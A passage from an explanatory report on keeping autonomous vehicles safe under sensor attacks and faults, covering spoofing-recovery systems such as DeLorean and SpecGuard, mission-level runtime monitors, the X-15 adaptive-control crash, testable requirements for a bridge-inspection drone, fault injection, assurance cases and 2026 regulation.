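4. It disconnects those sensors and uses a model of the vehicle to calculate forward from the last trusted state.
5. It combines the result with live readings from the remaining sensors and passes it to a recovery controller.

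The third and fifth steps matter because an earlier recovery method, LQR-O, disconnects every sensor after any alarm. In one test, the researchers attacked only two of a drone's five sensor types. LQR-O left the drone without a height reading, so the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10 and later landed 15 metres from its target. The table gives the share of simulated missions that each system completed.

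| Types of sensor attacked | Software sensors | PID-Piper | LQR-O | DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 84% | 100% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 88% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 82% | 82% |

With one type of sensor under attack, DeLorean lengthened missions by 2.4%, compared with 14.5% for LQR-O. DeLorean's success rate averaged 92.5% on four real vehicles, with no crashes. It used 5.5% to 9.2% more processor time, and recovery used 14% to 22% more battery.

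These results depend on open space. A 10-metre margin is reasonable in a field, but the bridge drone is only 5 metres from a girder. If the last trusted state is 15 seconds old and the drone has only its inertial unit for horizontal position, the errors assumed earlier add up to about 8 metres, even without a gust. Dash and colleagues also tested a slowly growing false signal that went undetected for a whole window. DeLorean still recovered the drone, but only after it had strayed 3.3 metres.

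The group's third system, SpecGuard, addresses this problem by teaching a recovery controller the rules of the mission. Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman (2024), in *SpecGuard*, wrote 12 rules in a formal language, such as

always (distance to obstacle > 5 metres)

They then trained a neural network in simulation with graded rewards, which depended on how well it kept each rule. When the rewards depended only on whether it kept a rule, the network broke rules in about 25% of cases even without an attack. With graded rewards it broke none in 500 missions, perhaps because it could learn to turn away before it came too close to an obstacle.

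The researchers also retested the older systems in simulated surroundings that included dense cities, and counted a mission as successful only if the vehicle finished within 5 metres of its target. Most of the attacks targeted one type of sensor and caused an immediate disturbance. DeLorean succeeded in about 46% of missions, although it had completed every mission with one attacked sensor type in the earlier tests. None of the five older systems did better, and 81% of DeLorean's failures were collisions. SpecGuard had no collisions and succeeded in 92.1% of missions, or 90.4% when the attacks were designed to escape detection.

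SpecGuard's results could similarly get worse in harder tests. It broke a mission rule in 24% of cases when attacks hit the satellite receiver and gyroscope together, compared with 13.5% for single attacks. It had no collisions in 40 missions on two real vehicles, but a system with a true collision rate of 7% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 40 missions without one. It also increased processor time by up to 15%. All three studies simulated attacks by altering sensor readings in software, rather than using a real transmitter or loudspeaker.

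PID-Piper and SpecGuard also reverse the usual roles in runtime assurance, because a learned controller takes over from a conventional one. The learned controller's success rate is an average over the attacks tested, not a guaranteed minimum. The bridge drone could use such a controller to finish its inspection, but it would still need a verified fallback.

### Replanning and sharing the work

Even with a good position estimate, the drone may no longer have time for the whole plan. Suppose that after losing its satellite signal it must fly at half speed and stay within sight of the markers. It has 12 minutes of battery left and needs four of them to return and land. These tasks remain, with times at half speed:

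| Task | Value | Minutes | Markers in sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main joint | 30 | 5 | Yes |
| Girder A | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Girder B | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Far pier | 15 | 6 | No |

The planner first removes the far pier, because the drone can no longer navigate there. It then looks for the most valuable set of tasks that fits into eight minutes, and chooses the main joint and one girder, for a total value of 40. If the drone continued in its original order, starting with the two girders, it would have two minutes left, too little to photograph the joint, and the total value would be 20. For a handful of tasks, the computer can check every combination, which also lets the designers work out in advance what the drone will do.

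A second drone could take over the tasks that the first has to drop, but only if it has spare battery and the sensors those tasks need. A jammer that slows both drones might remove that spare capacity when it is most needed. A compromised drone could also accept a task and never do it, or falsely report that it has finished. The group should count a task as complete only when usable photographs arrive, and give it to another drone if none arrive by a deadline. Someone would still have to check that the photographs show the right girder.

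### Checking commands against the whole mission

A fallback controller that prevents collisions does not stop a faulty planner from wasting the mission. For example, a planner could send the drone safely along the bridge until it no longer had enough battery to photograph the main joint. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, propose a monitor for this type of error. They describe a mission as

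*φ* = (*C*, *G*, *R*, *T*)

where *C* is the set of checkpoints the car must visit, *G* is the goal, *R* is the set of areas it must avoid and *T* is its remaining fuel budget. (This *R* is unrelated to the measure of resilience.) Before the car carries out a command, the monitor predicts its effects several steps ahead. It accepts the command only if, at every step, the car keeps a safe distance from other vehicles and the road edge and can still complete the mission. Otherwise the car slows down and follows its lane.

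Tsai and Hariri tested the monitor in a driving simulator by making the planner skip checkpoints, enter forbidden areas or waste time. They ran each method 108 times. The faulty planner completed 44% of missions without a monitor. A Simplex-style system that checked only driving safety also completed 44%, and it detected none of the mission errors. The new monitor raised the completion rate to 73% and cut the rate of forbidden-area violations from 31% to 15%. When the commands came from a learned driving policy, success rose from 28% to 75% in a smaller test of 36 runs.

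The monitor has to predict far enough ahead. Only 52% of missions were completed when it predicted one step, compared with 72% with four steps and 73% with six or eight. On runs without faults, it rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on the number of steps.

In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the fallback took over but could not save the mission, and 24 of the 30 involved a failure of basic driving safety. A verified fallback and a way to replan might therefore help more than a better monitor. The experiments put faults only into the planner's commands. If a spoofer gave the monitor a false position, the monitor could predict a successful mission for a car that was already in a forbidden area.

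### Learning from disruption

The methods described so far respond to each disruption in the same way, however often it happens. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar wanted some systems to be *antifragile*, and defined antifragility as the ability "to self-improve its resilience over (run)time". A drone that took 12 seconds to recover from its first satellite outage and four seconds from its tenth would fit this definition. One group described antifragility informally as the rate of change of resilience, so an antifragile system may still be bad at recovering, as long as it is improving.

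The argument for such systems is that designers cannot list every disruption in advance. A system with a fixed response may also fail the same way every time an attacker repeats a trick. A fleet could learn faster than one vehicle, because one drone's encounter with a new type of interference could prepare all the others.

Learning also changes the behaviour that people have to predict. If the drone changes its response after every flight, the operator's experience of earlier flights becomes less useful, and tests of last month's version may not apply to today's. An attacker can also influence what the drone learns. For example, they could cause harmless disagreements between the satellite receiver and the camera until the drone learned to ignore them, and then begin the real attack. Burton and colleagues list as an open question how to maintain safety after such a system changes.

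### The X-15 crash

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. One of the three aircraft had an adaptive control system, the MH-96, which continually adjusted its *gain*, or how strongly it responded to an error. A simple example shows why gain matters. Suppose a controller changes an error at each step according to

new error = (1 − *kg*) × old error

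where *g* is the effect of a standard correction and *k* is the gain. If *g* is 0.5 and *k* is 1, the error halves at each step. If *k* is 5, each step multiplies the error by −1.5, so an error of 1 metre becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4. A low gain makes the controller slow, and a very high gain makes it unstable.

The X-15 needed very different control gains in thick and thin air. According to Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, the MH-96 controller raised its gain until it detected the start of an oscillation and then lowered it. This kept the gain as high as possible throughout the flight. Pilots generally rated the X-15 with the MH-96 as good as or better than the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

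On 15 November 1967 the adaptive aircraft crashed, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Dydek and colleagues give this sequence:

- At 85,000 feet, an electrical disturbance slightly degrades the controls, and Adams switches to backups.
- The nose begins to drift sideways. At the peak of the flight, 266,000 feet, the aircraft points 15 degrees to the right of its path.
- The drift continues during the descent, and the aircraft enters a spin at five times the speed of sound.
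- At 118,000 feet Adams recovers from the spin, but the aircraft is now diving upside down.
- The MH-96 begins to oscillate and prevents any further recovery.
- The aircraft breaks up at about 65,000 feet.

NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes the adaptive control system as one of several contributors to the accident and traces the electrical fault to an experiment on board. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) identifies this as the only aerospace accident in which a crew died on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few crewed vehicles have used such systems, however, so the absence of other fatal accidents is weak evidence that adaptive control is safe.

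Dydek and colleagues reproduced most of the sequence in a simulation by assuming that the fault made one control surface 80% less effective. The MH-96 could change its gain, but that was not enough once the aircraft no longer behaved as its designers had assumed. Years of good flights had provided little evidence of how the system would behave after such a fault.

### Adapting within fixed limits

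Dydek and colleagues also designed a modern replacement, which combines a fixed baseline controller with an adaptive part meant to restore the baseline's normal performance after damage. The adaptive part ignores any error caused by a control surface reaching its limit, because otherwise it would keep commanding the surface to move further than it can. In simulation, the new controller completed the manoeuvre after the same fault. The researchers conclude that every X-15 flight would have been safe with a modern controller, but they tested only one assumed fault, and their model did not reproduce every event in the crash.

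NASA's Space Launch System, a large Moon rocket, uses a similar compromise. IEEE Control Systems Society's *Control of NASA's Space Launch System* (2019) describes a fixed-gain controller adjusted by an adaptive part. The adaptive part makes the controller respond more strongly when the rocket strays too far from its planned motion, and less strongly when it detects oscillations from the flexing structure or sloshing fuel. NASA wanted an aircraft test to show that the system hardly adapted while the fixed controller was performing well. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) describes the system's development for Artemis I, the rocket's first flight. Orr and VanZwieten warn that even mathematically rigorous adaptive controllers can look like a "black box" to cautious systems engineers, which is a reason to keep the adaptive part small.

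The bridge drone's designers could use the same idea by letting its software choose any gain *k* between 0.5 and 2. With *g* at 0.5, each step multiplies the error by a number between 0 and 0.75, so after ten steps at most 6% of the original error remains, even if the software has learned something false and picks the worst gain every time. This proof is easy because the example has only one error. In a real drone, rapid switching between gains can cause instability, as rapid switching between modes can, so the designers may also have to limit how fast *k* can change.

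The limits also have to cover damage and repairs. If a technician fits motors that double *g* to 1, a gain of 2 multiplies the error by −1 at each step, so the oscillation never dies away. The designers would have to verify the limits again before the next flight.

Some adaptations need no such proof, because a verified layer already limits the harm they can do. The drone could learn which girders to photograph first or how much light its cameras need. It should not be able to change its braking distance, the area it must avoid or its rule for landing. Engineers could still change these between flights, using the data the drone had recorded, if they verified the new version first.

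Fixed gain limits prevent the drone from adapting to some serious faults. If damage makes its corrections 80% less effective, the drone needs a gain of 5 to respond normally but can use only 2. The error then shrinks by just 20% a step, so about 11% remains after ten steps, compared with 0.1% for an undamaged drone at normal gain. A gust that was harmless before the damage could now push the drone into a girder. The drone should therefore stop the inspection and land if the gain stays at its upper limit for more than a moment.

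## Writing the requirement and showing that it is met

Testers can't check an instruction to land when the gain stays at its limit "for more than a moment" until someone decides how long a moment is. "Behave predictably" is even vaguer, and to test it they also need to know which components may be degraded or compromised, how badly, and what the drone must still do.

### A testable requirement for the drone

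*Defining required behaviour*, a guide from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, describes four steps. Engineers identify the hazards, work out which system behaviour could cause them, write safety requirements, and examine how security affects safety.

The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a professional network for safety engineers, also starts from what a vehicle should and should not do. It adds design objectives, such as tolerating inputs that differ from the training data, but acknowledges that these objectives are better supported by theory than by practice.

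Designers have to supply the numbers themselves. The bridge drone's requirement might read as follows:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Wind within the limits used in the error calculations, a surveyed bridge, a site closed to the public, a height of at most 11 metres and a planned path at least 5 metres from the steel |
| Components that may be bad | The satellite receiver, the radio link and the obstacle detector, singly or together. The marker may also go out of sight while the drone is in Hold mode. Everything else works as specified. |
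| How bad | The receiver may report any position or none. The link may lose, delay or replay any message, but nobody can forge a signed command. The detector may report any obstacles or none. |
| How long | From any moment after take-off until landing |
| Behaviour envelope | The drone shall stay at least 1 metre from the surveyed steel and inside the closed site. |
| Time to reach a reduced mode | The drone shall enter the mode given in the mode table within 0.5 seconds of its trigger. It shall land within 8 seconds of losing the marker in Hold mode. |
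| Confidence, accidental faults | 95% confidence that fewer than 1 fault in 1,000 takes the drone outside the envelope |
| Confidence, attacks | A worst-case calculation that covers every false reading allowed above, and no breach by an expert team with full access to the design for 20 working days |
| Mission | If only the obstacle detector fails, and by accident, the drone shall take at least half the planned photographs on 90% of flights. |

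The designers can check the envelope with figures they already have. While the marker is in view, an undetected false signal adds at most about 1.9 metres of error. The ordinary position error is 1 metre and a gust adds half a metre, so a drone 5 metres from the steel keeps a gap of at least 1.6 metres. If it loses the marker in Hold mode and takes eight seconds to land, it can drift 3.9 metres, which leaves 1.1 metres.

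The drone's half-second reaction time requires a small design change. The original plan was to wait two seconds for the marker and then descend for six seconds from 12 metres, which left no time for the drone to react. Lowering the maximum height to 11 metres shortens the descent to 5.5 seconds, so the wait, reaction and descent together take eight seconds.

The half second starts at the trigger, not at the start of the fault, because no monitor can be guaranteed to detect a hidden attack within a fixed time. Until the monitor detects the fault or attack, the drone must stay inside the envelope without the monitor's help.

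The requirement clearly does not cover an attack in which one person spoofs the receiver while another hangs a sheet over the marker during normal flight. An undetected false signal could then move the drone five metres in about 1.4 seconds. The designers could add a second marker, post a guard beside the first, or accept the risk.

### Requirements on what must never happen

Most engineering requirements describe what a system must do. In their US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Managing the Development and Integration of AI-Based Mission Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Fasano and Silva (2026) argue that learned systems also need "negative requirements", which state what the system must never do. Their examples include bans on entering restricted areas and a requirement to abort the mission when sensors degrade. They write mainly about undersea vehicles, whose operators often cannot intervene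 because sound carries messages slowly and unreliably through water.

Fasano and Silva want engineers to trace each prohibition to a specific hazard, law or ethical limit, and to manage it as formally as any other requirement. A separate program, which they call a sidecar, would check the mission software's decisions and block any that broke a prohibition. Ideally, a different contractor would build the sidecar, so that the people rewarded for mission performance could not relax the limits.

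This arrangement suits learned models because the prohibitions stay the same when the model changes. The drone's developers could retrain its obstacle detector every month and rerun the same tests on each version. But Fasano and Silva proposed this as a management framework and did not test it on a vehicle. Because the sidecar is a form of runtime assurance, a spoofed position could also make it respond incorrectly.

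Fasano and Silva define a negative requirement as one that holds "under any conditions", which is too strong if taken literally. No drone can stay a metre away from a girder if a gust hits it after all its motors have stopped. A negative requirement therefore needs the same list of assumptions as any other requirement.

Prohibitions can also conflict. Suppose the drone must never leave the closed site and must never fly within a metre of steel. If a gust pins it between a girder and the boundary, it may have to break one rule to keep the other. The designers should rank the prohibitions in advance, putting those that protect people first. Because a drone that never takes off breaks no prohibition, they also need at least one positive requirement, such as the mission clause in the table.

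### Why testing alone falls short

Although one flight can show that the drone is able to photograph a girder, no amount of flight testing can show that it will never hit one, because there are too many combinations of faults to try and rare failures take too long to appear.

Suppose the drone has 12 components, each of which can be working, degraded or compromised. That gives 3¹², or 531,441, combinations. At one minute per test, trying them all would take just over a year without a break. If the designers assume that at most two components are abnormal at once, the number falls to

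1 + (12 × 2) + (66 × 4) = 289

Each of the 12 components can be abnormal in two ways, which gives 24 cases with one abnormal component. There are 66 possible pairs of components, and each pair can be abnormal in four ways, which gives another 264 cases. Including the case in which everything works, there are 289 combinations with at most two abnormal components. Testing each for a minute takes less than five hours.

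The assumption behind the smaller number needs its own evidence, because low sun or a single jammer can affect three or four components at once. The designers should add a test for every common cause they can identify, however many components it affects.

The second difficulty is statistical. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

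*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. To show that the drone fails less than once in a million hours, the team needs about three million hours without a failure. That is 342 years of continuous flight for one drone, or more than three years for 100 drones. If one failure occurs, the total rises to about 4.7 million hours.

Kalra and Paddock (2016) made a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. To show with 95% confidence that such cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. A software update during that time could make the earlier miles much less relevant as evidence.

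Testing could take less time if testers could infer how a system behaves between the cases they have tried. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, a testing guide written at the US Institute for Defense Analyses, warn that a black box prevents such inferences. They therefore want testers to understand how a system makes its decisions and to have legal rights to its software and data.

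They also suggest treating risky systems like trainee doctors. The system first does its least dangerous work under supervision, while recording what it would have done in riskier situations. The bridge drone could fly under a pilot's control while its obstacle detector and planner ran in the background. This gathers experience with little added risk, but it cannot show how the flight would have continued if the drone had followed its own plan.

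### Why an attacker escapes both calculations

In the 289 combinations, "compromised" is a single condition, but a spoofer can choose among many false signals. If the attacker picks one of five false positions each second for ten seconds, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, possible attacks on the receiver alone, and testing one attack reveals little about the effects of the others.

The 3/*n* rule fails for a different reason. It holds only if future trials resemble past ones, but an attacker studies the system and looks for a case that the tests missed. Even three million safe hours would not bound the failure rate after an attacker found one.

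Porter and colleagues recommend measuring how quickly attackers can find a new weakness and how quickly developers can fix it. Suppose attackers need 30 days to find each new weakness and the developers need 10 days to fix it. If the attackers start looking again only after each fix, the drone is exposed for 10 days in every 40, or 25% of the time. If a fix takes 90 days, because the whole drone must be approved again, it is exposed 75% of the time. This is a useful measure of a developer's readiness, but the drone still needs an envelope that holds while it is exposed.

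### Fault injection

Engineers don't have to wait for rare faults to occur. In fault injection, they deliberately corrupt a reading, delay a message or switch off a component, and observe what the system does. For the bridge drone, each run would have five steps:

1. Choose a fault, its severity and the moment it starts.
2. Start the flight with everything working.
3. Inject the fault.
4. Record which mode the drone enters and how long it takes.
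5. Measure its smallest distance from the steel.

The requirement allows fewer than 1 accidental fault in 1,000 to take the drone outside the envelope. By the 3/*n* rule, the team needs about 3,000 runs without a breach, which is practical in simulation. But the faults must resemble those that occur in service, and the simulator must be realistic. If the simulator underestimates gusts, all 3,000 runs share the same error. The team should therefore repeat some of the runs with a real drone in an open field, using a virtual girder.

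Thorough testing takes a lot of work. Chen and colleagues' 2026 tests of seven robot models, which included delayed commands and noisy joint sensors, took 93,800 simulated runs. The researchers ran each model 200 times in each of 67 settings. One setting was undisturbed, and the other 66 correspond to 22 disturbances at three strengths.

Even if a model had succeeded in all 200 runs of one setting, this would have shown only that its failure rate there was below about 1.5%. Testing every pair of disturbances would add 2,079 settings per model, or about 2.9 million runs across all the models.

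A guided search can find dangerous faults much faster than random sampling. In *ML-Based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) tested two industrial driving systems, from NVIDIA and Baidu. Their program used a learned model of the car to predict which faults, at which moments, would do the most harm. It found 561 safety-critical faults in less than four hours, while several weeks of random injection found none.

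The random-injection result suggests that a randomly chosen fault at a randomly chosen moment is unlikely to cause an accident. But anyone who relied on it to assess attacks would have missed all 561 faults. The bridge drone's team needs random injection to estimate the risk from accidental faults, and a guided search to look for the worst cases.

### Attack exercises

Red teams of experts can find attacks that no list of faults includes. They might combine a spoofed signal with a sheet over the marker, or trick an operator into approving a bad route. Unlike a fixed set of tests, they can also change their methods after seeing how the drone responds. In Panda's simulations, monitors that caught a simple oscillating attack almost every time missed most of the attacks designed by an optimiser.

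The result depends on the team's skill, time and access. If three people fail to break the drone in 20 days, the designers learn only that those people could not do it in that time. The 3/*n* rule has no equivalent here, because attackers are not random samples from a known population. The requirement should therefore state the team's budget and access. The team should receive the source code, since a real attacker may steal it.

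### Proof of small parts

A formal proof shows mathematically that a model of a system satisfies a property in every case. Such a proof isn't possible for the whole drone, because nobody can write down what counts as a cable in an image, but the mode table is small enough for one.

A simplified version of the mode logic has five modes, four components that are each working or lost, and a two-second timer that counts in tenths. That gives

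5 × 2⁴ × 21 = 1,680 states

A program called a model checker can examine every state and every possible next step. It could prove, for example, that the drone always enters Land mode after losing both the radio link and the satellite signal, and that it cannot leave Land mode in the air.

Unlike a set of tests, this proof covers an attacker who adapts, because switching a jammer on and off in any pattern can only move the logic among the same 1,680 states. The proof covers only the logic, so the team needs other evidence that the monitor correctly recognises a lost component, that the software matches the model, and that the motors carry out their commands.

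### The assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence such as proofs, tests and attack exercises, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at Adelard, a British safety consultancy, wrote templates for such cases with funding from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl). The templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, monitors, learned sensors and changes to a system over time.

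Their method has three elements. A *claim* is a statement about the system, *evidence* is a fact that supports it, and an *argument* explains why the evidence is good enough. Engineers replace a vague claim with more precise ones until evidence can support each of them directly. Part of the drone's case might look like this:

- *Main claim:* The drone stays at least 1 metre from the steel when someone spoofs its satellite receiver.
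- *Claim if the monitor raises an alarm:* The drone stops using the receiver within half a second. The evidence is the proof of the mode logic and the fault-injection runs.
- *Claim if there is no alarm:* The false signal adds at most 1.9 metres of error. The evidence is the worst-case calculation and tests of the marker.
- *Side claim:* These two cases cover every possibility, and the half-second delay after an alarm uses no more than the remaining margin.

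The side claim is easy to overlook, because the other claims may all be true while the drone still drifts too far before it reacts. Bloomfield and colleagues use side claims to justify each step from the smaller claims to the larger one. They acknowledge that outline cases often omit side claims for brevity, but a real case would need them.

The method also requires engineers to look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt the case. A rebutting defeater, such as a test flight in which the drone came within 70 centimetres of the steel, suggests that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater only weakens the support for a claim, as when the team has tested the marker only in dry weather. The engineers must then answer the doubt, find more evidence or narrow the claim.

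Small doubts about supporting claims can add up to a large doubt about the main claim. If the main claim depends on five others and there is a 1% chance that each is wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 5%. With 20 claims and a 5% chance that each is wrong, it could be as high as 100%. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating overall confidence as a research topic, and in many cases they expect engineers to judge it in words.

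### Can an assurance case justify a decision already made?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that supports their argument. She argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

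The loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan supports her argument. The aircraft caught fire in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people aboard died. Its safety case had become a paperwork exercise and missed the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that people had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown successfully for some 30 years, and that this assumption had undermined the work on the safety case.

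Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, rename them "risk cases", and write them to make people think about what could go wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues list personal bias as a source of doubt and suggest writing a counter-case that tries to refute the main claim. They also held workshops in which outside experts looked for defeaters in their templates.

These changes help, but a team that wants approval can still choose weak objections that are easy to answer. Bloomfield and colleagues do not study methods for reducing bias. The drone's counter-case should therefore come from people who can delay the launch and whose pay does not depend on its date. An explicit case at least lets outsiders find gaps in the argument. Officials who approve a system without one may have the same bias, and nobody else can check their reasoning.

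### Rules and guidance in December 2026

Legal rules rarely state a complete requirement of this kind. UK defence guidance mentions predictability explicitly, and a US directive comes close to doing so. The relevant EU and UN rules instead call for robustness or a planned response to failure.

In the United States, Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its first version, from 2012, listed malfunctions, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the reissued directive, requires testing to show that weapons "function as anticipated" against adaptive adversaries. This resembles a demand for predictability, including against an attacker who learns. A weapon that cannot stay within the time, area and other limits its commander intended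 must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input.

The directive may have changed since. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days (by 3 September). The update was still pending when Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* in late July. Anyone writing a requirement should check for a newer version.

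Developers also have to recognise that such rules apply to them. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's AI centre asked programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre itself had counted several hundred that involved AI.

*Measuring Robustness*, a training card made with Dstl for UK defence project teams, advises developers to test systems with degraded inputs, spoofing and conflicting signals. It says a system should be able to switch to a predefined safe mode or refer the problem to a person. It adds that adaptation should not come "at the cost of predictability", and that adaptive responses must stay within acceptable and intended behaviour. This is close to a behaviour envelope, but the card is a discussion aid and not a binding rule. The Ministry of Defence sets out its policy on responsible AI separately, in JSP 936.

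Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. It also requires protection against attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It requires consistent performance but does not mention predictability. These duties were due to apply to many systems from 2 August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

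Article 15 does not apply directly to drones and cars covered by the EU's aviation and vehicle-approval laws. Instead, the Act requires the European Commission to take Article 15's requirements into account when writing new rules under those laws. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways while a driver stands ready to take over. If the system detects a failure, it must ask the driver to take control. If the driver does not respond, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins stopping, unless the failure is severe. This requirement is easier to test than Article 15 because it specifies a reduced mode and when that mode may begin.

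Before approving a car, the authority checks how the system reacts to a simulated failure in at least one unit. The regulation excludes multiple simultaneous failures from this check. In the 12-component example, 264 of the 289 combinations involve two abnormal components, so the authority would depend on the manufacturer's own analysis for those. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, which relies more heavily on the manufacturer's safety case.

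No treaty specifically regulates autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. But the convention's members make decisions by consensus, and the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

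The conference instead gave a group of experts until the end of 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened overnight. A text shown at about 2 a.m. still included "negotiate" and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions. Both were gone by 3:30, reportedly after Russian objections.

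Early in the year, some participants had already complained that the experts' draft lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems altogether. Such a ban would need a definition of "unpredictable" that states could apply to a real weapon, including one whose link is jammed or whose position data is false.
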